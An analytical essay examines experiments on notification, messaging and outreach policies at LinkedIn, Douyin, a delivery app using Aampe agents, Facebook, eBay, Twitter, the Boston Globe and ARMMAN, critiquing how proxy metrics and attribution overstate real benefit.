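Some notifications plausibly help the people who get them. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) describes a trial in which LinkedIn sent new members one or two notifications in their first week, encouraging them to build their network. Many had previously received none. Average engagement rose, mainly among the members most likely to drop out. This targeting was legitimate if those members benefited from the network, but higher engagement alone is not enough to show that they did.

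*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes LinkedIn's later system, which can send a notification as a push, show it as a badge on the app's icon, or do nothing. The system has three kinds of reward: one for the predicted chance of a click, one for actual visits between one decision and the next, and a negative one for the volume of notifications. Visits again count whether or not a notification caused them.

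STEPS combines its rewards using a weight, λ, whereas LinkedIn's decision transformer keeps its rewards separate. The transformer predicts a range of likely returns for each reward, given the user's situation, and its operator chooses which percentile of that range to request, such as the 70th. In a series of live tests, requesting a higher percentile for clicks raised the click-through rate, the share of notifications that people click.

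To collect training data, LinkedIn added some random decisions to its previous policy for 2% of its users over one week. The random decisions make the logs better evidence of cause and effect than logs from a policy that always follows its own rule. In week-long tests, the new system raised the number of sessions by 0.72% and reduced notification volume by 1.68%, with no significant change in click-through rate.

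Unlike Douyin's penalty for disabled notifications, the penalty for volume doesn't depend on anyone complaining, so a policy that constantly sends notifications to someone like Ben would be penalized. But the penalty applies to welcome notifications too.

LinkedIn counts a new session when at least 30 minutes have passed since the last one, so the number of sessions doesn't show how long members spend on the site. An hour of reading is one session if a member does it all at once, but four if notifications split it into 15-minute visits at least 30 minutes apart. The new policy could therefore raise the metric by breaking up the same amount of reading. Ocejo and colleagues don't report time spent, so this remains a possibility.

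LinkedIn's results for earlier versions show that the metrics can diverge. The basic version raised sessions by 0.51% but lowered the click-through rate by 0.66%, so people visited more while the notifications became less relevant by LinkedIn's own measure. Badges may explain some of this, since they can prompt a visit without a click. The next improvement reduced volume by 1.18% and raised the click-through rate by 0.43%, with no significant change in sessions. Total clicks must therefore have fallen by about 0.75%, and the rate rose because the number of notifications fell by more. Members probably benefited from getting fewer notifications they would have ignored, but the higher rate doesn't mean that more people found something useful.

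### Short tests and slow effects

The tests at Douyin and LinkedIn lasted one or two weeks, which is normal. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that most tests in the industry run for two weeks or less, although the platforms care about results over quarters or years.

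A short test of a notification policy can miss a later reversal in its effect. Facebook filtered one group's notifications so that only relevant ones got through, and ran the experiment for more than a year. The group at first spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year it spent more. Meta's analysts published the result in 2022 as a way to increase both satisfaction and use. Sigerson and colleagues report the direction of these changes but not their size, so the experiment doesn't show how much a platform could gain.

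Such a reversal could happen because users turn notifications off. Suppose users open an app 5 days a week if they have notifications on and 3 days a week if they have them off. Under the present policy, 1% of those with notifications on turn them off each week. A gentler policy halves that rate, but it sends fewer reminders, so users with notifications on open the app only 4.6 days a week. After two weeks, users under the gentler policy are about 8% less active, and most companies would abandon it. If kept, it would overtake the present policy in about week 45. After a year, 77% of its users would still have notifications on, compared with 59% under the present policy, and they would be slightly more active overall, at 4.23 days a week against 4.19.

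A short test can account for some of this later loss if it penalizes disablement heavily enough. In the example, the platform loses two active days a week, or about 100 over a year, for each person who turns notifications off. In training, STEPS used values of λ no higher than 1, so a disablement never counted for more than one active day. If Douyin's users resemble those in the example, that penalty is far too small, and ByteDance would have to rely on tracking disablement separately, as it did in the test.

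Most workshop participants thought that reversals are rare and that published accounts exaggerate them because they make good stories. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks was the same as after two months in 95% of them. This is reassuring for ordinary changes, but two months would not be long enough to detect the reversal in the example. Platforms also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the long tests are not a representative sample.

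The participants named changes to the quality or relevance of content as one of the exceptions, and filtering notifications is such a change. When Facebook removed some quality measures, including one against clickbait, from its ranking for one group, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. YouTube lost 0.5% of watch time three weeks after demoting "trashy" videos, but by three months watch time had risen above that of a holdout group.

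More often, an effect changes in size but not direction. At Pinterest, badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but by only 2.5% in the long run. At Douyin, an alternative training method for the execution agent gave an early jump in activity that faded almost to nothing. Effects can also grow. Participants said that a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect builds up at a steadily slowing rate, a two-week test would detect only about 28% of it. The long-run effect is even harder to measure when the system learns during the test. Horizon's policy, for example, began level with its rival and then improved.

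Companies try to estimate long-term results from short-term metrics that have predicted them in the past. One participant warned that this invites "metric gaming". If past experiments show that people active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, a team could send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but its link with day 60 came from people who had their own reasons to return, and a reminder doesn't give anyone such a reason. The participant offered this as an illustration and didn't attribute it to a named company. A policy trained to raise day-7 activity could find the same schedule by trial and error.

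## Messaging agents tested on 8.8 million inactive app users

*Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) describes a trial in which a delivery app used learning software for 11 months to message people who had stopped using the app. These people opened the app through a notification on over 50% more days than people who got the app's ordinary messages, but the number of days on which they ordered something barely changed.

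All three authors work for Aampe, the company that sells the software, and they don't name the app, so outsiders can't check the figures. They did publish the weak results along with the strong ones.

### How an agent chooses a message

Aampe gives each user an "agent", a set of small decision modules that learns how to write to that person. Marketers supply the parts of the messages, such as greetings, offers and tones of voice. The agent picks one option from each set, and the system sends the available message that best matches those choices. Five greetings, four tones and ten offers make 200 combinations, but the agent has to learn about only 19 parts. It also chooses the channel, such as a push notification, an e-mail or a text message, and decides the day, the hour and how often to write, considering when the user tends to use the app.

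The agent learns by Thompson sampling. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (Abboud, Hanna and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same software, describes the method. The agent keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option. To choose, it draws a rate at random from each range and takes the option with the highest draw.

Suppose a cheerful tone has worked 30 times out of 100 and a plain tone 2 times out of 10. The plausible rates run from about 22% to 40% for the cheerful tone and from 6% to 52% for the plain one, which has a wider range because it has been tried only ten times. The plain tone gets the higher draw about 30% of the time, so the agent keeps trying it until it has enough evidence to drop it. For an option with no data, the agent starts from the results of similar users.

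### A reward meant to count only caused effects

To decide whether a message worked, the system first scores what the user did around that time:

Y = Σ wₑwₜ

The sum covers the user's recorded actions, such as opening the app, putting something in the basket or ordering it. The weight wₜ shrinks as the time between the action and the message grows. The weight wₑ depends on how well the action predicts the operator's goal:

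wₑ = ln(P(e | goal) / P(e | no goal))

Suppose the goal is an order, and users open the app in 90% of the periods that lead to an order and 60% of those that don't. Opening the app then has a weight of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If users fill a basket in 30% of the periods that lead to an order and 5% of those that don't, filling a basket has a weight of ln 6, or about 1.79.

This score alone would credit the message with things the user would have done anyway. The system therefore uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the user's score with the change among similar users who got no message. If the user's score rises from 2 to 5 while the similar users' scores rise from 2 to 4, the message gets credit for 1 point instead of 3.

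Aampe has evidently thought about the difference between outcomes attributed to a message and outcomes caused by it. Wheeler's *Choosing Target Events for Agentic Learning* advises against rewarding agents for events with a fixed date. If an agent writes to someone on 29 June and their subscription renews on 1 July, the renewal would have happened without the message. An agent rewarded for renewals would learn only when subscriptions are due to renew.

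These estimates, like those from old notification logs, can still be too high if the agent tends to message people who are about to return anyway. The random draws in Thompson sampling reduce this bias but don't remove it.

The weights create another problem. People who are about to order dinner open the app first, so opens get a positive weight. An agent that causes extra opens therefore earns a reward even if the extra visitors only look around. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. A better comparison wouldn't solve it, because the message did cause the opens and the difference-in-differences design correctly gives it credit for them.

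Abboud and colleagues also reduce each estimated effect to a success or failure. If any positive effect counts as a success, a message that causes an extra open in 20% of cases will score higher than one that causes an extra order in 5%. Jeunen and colleagues refer readers to Abboud and colleagues' paper for the technical details, so the delivery app's agents probably learned in much the same way.

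### What changed over 11 months

The trial randomly assigned about 8.8 million users, 90% to the agents and 10% to a holdout group that received the app's ordinary messages. No group went without messages, so, as at Douyin, the trial can't show whether either system did better than sending none.

Marketers added and refined content for the first four months, then the agents ran without their involvement on a fixed library for the next seven. The table shows the change in days per user relative to the holdout group. "Intent" covers early steps towards a purchase, and "conversions" covers later ones.

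| Days with | Four months with marketers | Seven months without |
|---|---|---|
| Opens credited to notifications | +65.3% (±1.31) | +57% (±0.11) |
| Any engagement | +2.8% (±0.19) | +2.4% (±0.21) |
| Intent | +0.3% (±0.23) | +0.2% (±0.27) |
| Conversions | +0.3% (±0.24) | +0.2% (±0.27) |

Jeunen and colleagues don't define the ± values. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the gain in conversions is barely distinguishable from zero in the first phase and not distinguishable in the second. If they are standard errors, it isn't distinguishable from zero in either phase. The gains in credited opens and engagement are clear either way.

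A gain of 0.3% could still be worth having. If these users ordered on one day a month on average, that gain would mean about 24,000 extra order days a month among the 7.9 million people the agents messaged. In one category that mattered to the business, days with conversions rose by 1.2% (±0.62) in the first phase. The value of orders did not fall to offset the extra conversions.

The small holdout group made the conversion result more uncertain. For groups of size n₁ and n₂, the uncertainty depends on 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, so most of it comes from the smaller group. Splitting the same users equally would have reduced the ± values by about 40%, from 0.27 to 0.16, which might have been enough to tell whether the 0.2% was real. But it would also have kept the agents from 3.5 million more people, a drawback if the company expects the agents to do better.

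Jeunen and colleagues conclude that agents can sustain the gains for months without supervision and that active marketers add a further 12–26%. The 26% comes from the fall in the intent and conversion gains between the two phases, but that fall is much smaller than the uncertainty in either phase. The falls in credited opens and engagement are easier to believe, but no group kept its marketers for the full 11 months, so the season or users' growing boredom with notifications could have caused them rather than the marketers' absence. The gains rose while the marketers were active, held steady for about four months and declined towards the end.

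### Why opens could rise so much more than orders

Part of the gap may come from different starting points, because 65.3% of a small number can equal 2.8% of a large one. Suppose the holdout group had 100 days with engagement and opened the app through a notification on 4.3 of them. A 65.3% rise would add 2.8 such days, which could account for the whole rise in engagement if every extra open were a new visit.

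If the holdout group had instead opened the app through a notification on 20 of the 100 days, the same rise would add 13 such days. Engagement would still have risen by only 2.8 days, so on the other ten or so, people would have used the app anyway, or opened it and left without doing anything that counted as engagement. Jeunen and colleagues don't report how often the holdout group opened the app through a notification, so readers can't tell from the published figures how many of the opens were new.

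People who were going to return anyway could easily produce such extra opens. For example, a woman might order a takeaway on the last Friday of each month and count as inactive by the third week. Having learned when she uses the app, the agent sends a notification at six o'clock that Friday, and she taps it instead of the app's icon. Credited opens rise by one, but her days with engagement and her orders stay the same. Timing messages by people's habits makes such coincidences more likely, even if the agent is not rewarded for them.

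The count also includes only push notifications. If the ordinary system relied more on e-mail and the agents moved the same messages to push, credited opens would rise even if people used the app no more often. Sending more notifications would have a similar effect. Jeunen and colleagues don't say how many messages each group received or through which channels.

These explanations are interpretations of the figures that the trial didn't test. There is also no evidence that the agents gamed the metric, since their designers tried to reward effects the agents caused and reported orders as well as opens. But an operator who looked only at credited opens would have greatly overestimated what the agents achieved.

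A message can also change when people do something without changing how many do it. Jeunen and Wheeler (2025), in *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging*, tested the same software on 6.4 million users of an app for filing tax returns. Agents messaged half of them, and the other half received the ordinary campaign. From three weeks to one week before the deadline, the agents' group had clearly filed more returns, but by the deadline the other group had caught up. If the company had stopped the trial a week early, it would have credited the agents with returns that people were going to file anyway. Jeunen and Wheeler present the result as a change in timing, which was still useful to the company because it spread the work over more weeks.

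The paper also reports 21% fewer unsubscriptions from e-mail. This is also an attributed outcome, because it compares unsubscriptions triggered by the agents' messages with those triggered by ordinary messages. Someone who has grown tired of the app's messages in general will unsubscribe through whichever one arrives next.

### What advertisers learned about attribution

Advertisers have the same problem with clicks. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2016) illustrate it with an invented jewellery campaign in an early version of their study of advertising on Facebook. Of the people who never saw the ads, 0.02% bought something, compared with 0.9% of those who saw them and 2.8% of those who clicked. The targeting system had sent the ads to people who were likely to buy anyway, so these figures don't support the marketing team's conclusion that the ads work and that clicking makes people buy.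 The people who saw no ads were mostly men, who rarely buy this jewellery, and those who clicked were six times as likely to belong to the shop's loyalty club.

Large experiments at eBay showed how misleading clicks can be. eBay paid search engines to show its ads above the ordinary results, including when someone searched for its own name. Someone who searches for "eBay" is already on the way there, and may click an ad at the top instead of the free link below. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, found no measurable short-term benefit from these brand-name ads. Returns from paid search as a whole were a fraction of what non-experimental estimates had suggested. The woman who taps a notification on her usual Friday is doing much the same as someone who clicks an ad on the way to eBay.

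Analysts can fail to correct for such differences even with a lot of data about each person. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, tested such corrections with 15 randomised experiments on Facebook. They set aside the randomised control group, estimated each campaign's effect from the remaining data, and compared these estimates with the experimental results. In half of the experiments, every method got the percentage increase in purchases wrong by a factor of three. Most errors were overestimates, but some methods substantially underestimated the effect.

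People who see an ad differ from those who don't for several reasons. Heavy internet users see more ads and do more of everything else online, including shopping. The platform favours users who are predicted to buy, and competing advertisers' bids affect which users are left to see the ad. For some campaigns, correcting the estimate would have taken new data with more explanatory power than all the data the researchers already had.

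A larger study, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), used newer methods to analyse 663 Facebook experiments, with over 5,000 pieces of information about each user. "Matching" compares people who saw the ad with people who were about as likely to see it but didn't. "Double machine learning" predicts both who will see the ad and who will buy, then looks for a relationship between the errors in the two predictions. The table gives the median estimated increase across the experiments.

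| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the median was nearly five times too high with double machine learning and nearly 13 times too high with matching. Both methods did worse for campaigns aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser. These people buy more often, so more of the sales would have happened without the ads. Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the models. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show an ad, and it doesn't normally keep all the details that determined who saw which ad.

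These results suggest caution about the messaging agents' reward, which also relies on comparisons with similar users. The error may be smaller for the agents because they also compare each user with that user's own earlier behaviour and choose partly at random. Any error in the reward can mislead an agent's learning, but it can't distort the 11-month trial's comparison with the randomly chosen holdout group.

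The earlier test that Abboud and colleagues report is weaker in this respect. It ran for three weeks on 6.4 million users of an app for rides and food delivery, and the agents sent notifications in addition to the ordinary ones. Users were randomly assigned to two groups, but the analysis then matched people who had received at least one message with people in the control group who had received none. In that comparison, the share of users who bought through three features of the app rose by 0.07 to 0.48 percentage points. Some of that rise may be due to which users received a message rather than to the messages themselves.

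Attributed outcomes can still be useful if experiments show how to interpret them. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) trains a model on 2,226 experiments at Meta to predict an ad campaign's causal effect from summary figures, including the number of purchases credited to the last ad a person clicked. On campaigns not used in training, the model explained 88% of the variation in extra purchases per dollar, whereas crediting ads with purchases made within seven days of a click explained 19%.

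The difference was smaller for decisions, presumably because many campaigns are so good or bad that even a poor estimate gives the right answer. Decisions based on the model differed from those based on the experiments in 8–12% of campaigns, compared with 12–20% for last-click attribution. An operator of messaging agents could similarly run holdout groups for some campaigns and use them to calibrate the credited opens in the rest. The operator would need to check the calibration whenever the agents changed, since a policy that learns to raise credited opens may change how those opens relate to orders.

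### When users affect each other

A holdout group gives the right comparison only if the policy does not affect the people in it. On a social network the policy often does affect them, because users compete for the same attention.

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analyses an experiment on about 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. Twitter chose a random third of these users and, for two weeks, multiplied the relevance scores of their posts by 16, so other people saw the posts more often and higher up. The boosted users received on average 456 more likes, replies and reposts than the rest. In the following two weeks, they spent about six more minutes (1%) on Twitter.

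Twitter couldn't have gained 1% by boosting everyone. The system ranks posts by their scores, so multiplying every score by 16 leaves the order unchanged. Boosted users gained attention that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

Suppose 100 people share 1,000 likes a day, or ten each. If the platform boosts half of them, they might get 15 each and the others 5. In a randomised comparison, boosting would appear to triple a person's likes, although the total hasn't changed. If the platform boosts only one person, who also gets 15, the other 99 lose about 0.05 likes each. The comparison then gives nearly the right effect for that one person, but it still doesn't predict the effect of boosting everyone.

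The Twitter experiment was close to the second situation. The boosted users were only about 0.8% of active users, and Mummalaneni and colleagues consider the effect on the others minimal. They estimate how much one additional like or reply changes a user's later activity, so that the result doesn't depend on how many people the platform boosts. Each one added an average of 8.4 seconds on Twitter, but over two minutes for the most responsive 1% of users. They suggest that platforms direct more attention to such users, who tend to have many connections and older accounts but visit less regularly. The extra time these users spend helps the platform's advertising revenue whether or not it benefits them.

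Interference could also affect a delivery app, where customers share couriers. If the agents persuaded many people to order at seven on a Friday, the holdout group would wait longer for their food and might order less. The agents would then look better than they were, and the distortion could be large because 90% of users were assigned to them. The agents could instead look worse than they were if people passed on their offers to friends in the holdout group. Jeunen and colleagues don't examine either possibility. A rise of 0.3% in order days among people who seldom order is unlikely to have kept many couriers busy, but a more successful policy might cause longer waits.

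One remedy is to assign whole areas to each group, so that people who compete for the same couriers get the same treatment. eBay's experiments randomised by area, using 210 American media markets. But a comparison of 210 markets is much noisier than one of millions of individuals, and would probably not detect an effect as small as 0.3%.

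## Outreach checked against the final outcome: newspaper discounts and health calls

The delivery app could count orders within weeks, but some outcomes take years to observe. The *Boston Globe* wanted to offer discounts to the digital subscribers who would then bring in the most revenue over three years. In India, researchers at Google and the charity ARMMAN could see each week whether mothers listened to recorded health messages, but not whether the messages led them to take better care of themselves. Both teams trained a policy on early signals and later checked it against a measure closer to the outcome they wanted.

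### Choosing people by risk or by effect

Companies have often tried to prevent cancellations, or "churn", by predicting which customers are likely to leave and sending them an offer. But those customers are not necessarily the ones an offer would persuade to stay. The table gives an invented example.

| Group of 1,000 subscribers | Cancel without an offer | Cancel with an offer | Kept by the offer |
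|---|---|---|---|
| Disaffected | 600 | 580 | 20 |
| Undecided | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Inattentive | 50 | 70 | −20 |

If the company can make 1,000 offers and ranks people by their risk of cancelling, it chooses the disaffected and keeps 20 subscribers it would have lost. Ranking them by the effect of the offer selects the undecided and keeps 100. Ranking them by how likely they are to stay after an offer would be worst, because it selects the inattentive. Of these, 930 stay, but the offer loses the company 20 subscribers by reminding them to cancel.

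Offers also cost money when they go to people who would have stayed anyway. The *Globe*'s first discount took $1.94 a week off the price for eight weeks, or $15.52 in total. In the example, 700 of the undecided would have stayed without the discount, so the paper gives up about $10,900 to keep 100 subscribers, or $109 each. Among the disaffected, it gives up about $6,200 to keep 20, or $310 each.

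In *Retention Futility* (2018), Eva Ascarza argued for choosing customers by how much outreach would affect them, and warned in the subtitle that targeting high-risk customers "might be ineffective". Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, cite it among recent work that used field experiments to measure the effects of retention offers. They also describe an earlier experiment by Ascarza and two colleagues at a telecommunications company, where an attempt to prevent churn increased it. The proposed explanation was that the company's message made customers less reluctant to switch plans and drew their attention to their past usage. The attempt failed for the company, but some of the customers who left may have been better off.

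### Predicting three years of revenue from six months

Yang and colleagues ran the *Globe*'s first experiment in August 2018, with about 45,000 digital subscribers. They sent 806 of them an email saying their price had dropped from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. Subscribers with a higher predicted risk of cancelling were more likely to get the discount, but selection was partly random for everyone.

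Six months later, the researchers recorded how much each subscriber had paid and how many articles they had read in each of the website's 20 most visited sections. These measures are "surrogates", early outcomes that stand in for a later one. The researchers used earlier subscribers' records to train a model that predicts three-year revenue from the surrogates and the data the newspaper already had on each person. They call this prediction the surrogate index. For example, if earlier subscribers who were still paying and reading regularly after six months brought in an average of $600 over three years, a similar subscriber in the experiment who is doing the same gets an index of $600.

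In a randomised experiment, the index gives the right average effect if the discount influences long-term revenue only through the surrogates. But the discount may lead some people to expect another discount and cancel in the second year when none comes. The index misses this loss if they paid and read normally for the first six months.

The surrogates must also predict revenue as they did in the past. If only devoted subscribers used to read a section, the model learns that its readers tend to stay. An email that gets casual subscribers to read that section would raise their index without making them more devoted. A policy trained on the index would favour such emails. This is again the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

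Choosing whom to treat requires less accuracy than measuring the effect. Yang and colleagues show that the index leads to the best policy if it gets the sign of the effect right for each type of subscriber. If a discount would earn $30 from one type and the index predicts only $10, the policy still makes the offer. The policy loses money only if the index shows a gain where there would be a loss, or the reverse.

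To learn the policy, the researchers first predicted each subscriber's index with and without the discount. They then corrected the prediction for whichever of the two the subscriber actually got:

score = prediction + (index − prediction) / probability of that treatment

Suppose a subscriber had a 10% chance of getting the discount and got it. If the model predicted $300 and the index was $320, the score is 300 + 20/0.1 = $500. The error counts ten times because this person also represents nine similar people who paid the ordinary price. Individual scores are very noisy, but if the probabilities are known, their average is right even when the model predicts badly. A classifier then learns which characteristics go with a higher score for the discount, and training penalises its mistakes according to the revenue they would lose.

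The policy would give the discount to 21% of subscribers. Yang and colleagues estimate that it would raise three-year revenue by $40 per subscriber compared with offering nothing, with a 95% confidence interval from $10 to $75. That average includes people who get no discount, so the gain is about $190 for each person who gets one. Many of the subscribers most likely to cancel would get the discount, but so would an even larger share of some groups that were very unlikely to cancel.

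### The check against real revenue

By February 2020, the researchers had 18 months of actual revenue from the first experiment. They trained one policy on an index that predicted 18-month revenue and another on the actual revenue, then evaluated both on the actual revenue. The policy trained on the index earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers.

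Simpler proxies did worse. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months were not detectably better than offering no discount, perhaps because a discount lowers early revenue from everyone who would have stayed anyway, while much of the benefit comes later. An index built from only the first month also failed, because the discount was still running and subscribers had not yet reacted to the return of the full price.

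The check supports the surrogate index, but it doesn't rule out a loss of $24 per subscriber, which would be large compared with the projected three-year gain of $40. The check also covers only half of the period the *Globe* cared about.

In a second experiment, in July 2019, the researchers sent 5,688 of about 95,000 subscribers a thank-you email, a $20 gift card or one of four discounts. Under the policy they learned from the results, 23% of subscribers would get nothing, 25% would get only the thank-you email, and nearly everyone else would get one of the two smallest discounts. The estimated gain was $30 per subscriber ($12 to $50), or $2.8 million. Together with $1.7 million from the first experiment, this accounts for the $4–5 million that Yang and colleagues report. Both amounts are projections from the surrogate index, so the newspaper had not yet earned this money.

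Even a perfect surrogate for revenue would measure what the *Globe* earns rather than whether subscribers benefit. A subscriber who forgets to cancel brings in as much revenue as one who reads the paper every morning. Reading counts in the index only as far as it predicts payment. The policy is also rewarded for withholding discounts from loyal readers who will pay full price, although they would benefit from paying less.

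### How the algorithm chooses which mothers to phone

ARMMAN contacts people to improve an outcome of their own. Its mMitra programme sends pregnant women and new mothers a weekly recorded message until the child is one. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone the women to answer questions and encourage them to listen, but they have time for only a few hundred calls a week among many thousands of women.

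*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a "restless bandit" problem. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler chooses which arms to pull. The problem is "restless" because women start and stop listening whether or not anyone phones them.

Each week, the system counts a woman as engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The policy's reward is the number of engaged women. To predict the effect of a call, the system needs each woman's chance of being engaged next week with and without a call, both if she is engaged now and if she is not. One woman's record is too short to estimate these four probabilities, so the researchers sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters with similar listening habits. A model then assigns each new woman to a cluster using details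 from her registration, such as age, education and income.

The system next calculates a priority score for each woman, called the Whittle index. If the policy got a bonus for every week it didn't phone her, her index would be the smallest bonus that made not phoning her as good as phoning her. The index is therefore high if a call would achieve a lot. Health workers phone the women with the highest scores, and the next week the system updates each woman's state and ranks them again.

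Suppose Asha and Meena have both stopped listening. Asha has a 10% chance of listening next week without a call and 50% with one. Meena's chances are 60% and 70%. Once either is listening, she has an 80% chance of continuing each week. If nobody phones them again, a call to Asha adds about 1.3 weeks of listening in total, and a call to Meena adds about 0.13 weeks. Meena is more likely to be listening after a call, but she would probably have come back without one.

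### The effect on listening

Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups for seven weeks in 2021. In the first group, ARMMAN phoned only women who asked for a call. In the second, it also phoned about 225 women a week in order of enrolment. In the third, the algorithm chose which 225 or so women it phoned each week. By the end, about 20% of the women in each of the last two groups had received one of these additional calls.

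Listening declined in all three groups. To measure the decline over the seven weeks, the researchers counted each week in which a woman who had been engaged at the start no longer was, then subtracted the weeks gained by others. The total was 1,944 weeks in the group without extra calls. It was 622 weeks (32%) lower in the group whose calls were chosen by the algorithm (p = 0.044) and 101 weeks (5%) lower in the group called in order of enrolment (p = 0.74). The 622-week difference is about 0.4 extra weeks of listening for each call the algorithm chose.

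The direct comparison between the algorithm and calling in order of enrolment had a p-value of 0.098. Mate and colleagues call this significant at a threshold of 0.1, but it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The trial is therefore better evidence that the algorithm's calls helped than that the algorithm did better than calling in order of enrolment.

*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, in which 9,000 women took part, comparing two ways of training the prediction model. The older method makes the predicted probabilities as accurate as possible. "Decision-focused learning" instead adjusts the model so that the calls chosen from its predictions lead to as much listening as possible, since errors about women who would never be near the top of the list don't affect who gets called. Compared with no calls, decision-focused learning reduced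 the decline in listening by 31%, and the older method reduced it by 10%. ARMMAN has used the system since April 2022, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers.

### Why trials of such policies are hard to interpret

Ordinary statistical tests assume that participants' results are independent. When the number of calls is fixed, however, whether a woman gets one depends on how the others rank. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) points out that the confidence intervals in the earlier analyses were therefore not guaranteed to be valid. Those analyses were also imprecise because they compared whole groups, including women who never got a call and whose changes in listening only added noise.

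Boehmer and colleagues instead ran the algorithm on the control group as well, without phoning anyone in it. They then compared the women who got calls with the women the algorithm picked in the control group. In simulations, this usually cut the width of the confidence intervals by more than half.

The researchers applied the method to the 9,000-woman trial, where health workers phoned 60% of the women in each treatment group over six weeks. After ten weeks, they could not establish in any analysis that the older method's calls had a positive effect on average. For decision-focused learning, the lower end of the interval for the average effect was around zero. But the women it selected in the early weeks clearly listened more because of the calls, and the effect seemed to persist over 25 weeks of follow-up. For the older method, the researchers found an effect of early calls only after adjusting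 for differences between the women.

Good targeting should produce this pattern. If the algorithm prioritizes the women who benefit most, later calls go to women who benefit less, and the average benefit falls. A trial with a large budget can therefore make a useful ranking look ineffective.

Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*, propose another way to reduce the noise. If swapping two women between groups would leave everyone's calls unchanged, the analyst can swap them on paper and get a second trial whose results are already known. In their tests, averaging over all such swaps reduced the estimation error by up to about 70%. Members of the ARMMAN project took part in both methodological studies, so outsiders have yet to provide a similar check.

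### Whether more listening changed behaviour

Listening is still a proxy for benefit. Earlier studies linked mMitra's messages to better knowledge and infant care, but a woman who listens only because someone phoned her may benefit less than one who would listen anyway.

*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) followed 60,464 women who had enrolled in 2022. Calls increased listening by an average of 7.4 seconds per message over the next 12 messages. The researchers then surveyed some of the women about their health knowledge and behaviour. Their main analysis compared 218 women whose listening had risen relative to others' with 218 similar women from the control group. This selection makes a benefit easier to find, because women who start listening more may also be more motivated to look after their health. Even so, the difference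 in total survey scores was not significant (p = 0.13), and it was smaller when the researchers included everyone surveyed.

A later study, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), followed 34,453 women in three cohorts, grouped by the month they enrolled (October, November or December 2023). Interviewers asked the women about the period after birth without knowing which of them had received calls. The table gives the three results the researchers highlight, for the first two cohorts.

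| Survey answer | Control group | Women who got a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Six more women in every hundred taking calcium would be a worthwhile gain from one phone call, but the difference could be due to chance. The tables for these cohorts cover 22 questions, and only two have p-values below 0.05. If the calls had no effect and the answers were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of two or more such results. Dasgupta and colleagues also describe the iron result as significant, although its p-value is above 0.05.

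The researchers interpret the birth-weight result as evidence of better knowledge, which is doubtful. About 99% of the women in both groups said they knew their baby's weight. Answers to the follow-up question counted as correct only if the weight was at least 2.5 kg, so a mother who accurately reported 2.3 kg got no credit. The difference could mean that fewer babies were underweight, which would matter more than knowledge, but it could also be due to chance or to differences between the women who answered.

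The survey found no significant difference in the third cohort, which had more than a third of the participants. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that these women already listened more, so additional listening taught them little. That is plausible, but they had not predicted the result. Verma and colleagues (2026) repeat the favourable figures and the total of 34,453 women but omit the third cohort's result. They conclude that more engagement "translates directly" into better health behaviour, which is stronger than the evidence allows.

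The groups in the survey were not fully comparable either. The treated group included only women who had answered the health worker's call, about 77% of those selected. The control group had no such filter, so it probably included more women who were hard to reach. Everyone in the final comparison answered the survey call, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. Matching the women by Whittle index doesn't solve it, because the system calculates the index before anyone knows who will answer.

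Even if the calls did improve behaviour, the study can't show that listening was the reason. The health worker may have answered a question about calcium during the call. The call would then affect health in a way that listening doesn't measure, which would violate the surrogate condition from the newspaper study. The mothers would still benefit, but a policy that chooses them by their expected gain in listening might miss those who would benefit most from the conversation.

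A more decisive trial would name one behaviour in advance as its main outcome and survey everyone the algorithm selected, whether or not they answered the call. If the calcium result is real and the women who didn't answer gained nothing, the difference would shrink from 6.2 to about 4.8 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, the trial would need about 1,300 completed interviews in each group, compared with the 701 and 850 that the 2025 study obtained across all three cohorts.

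## AI companions and assistants that message users first

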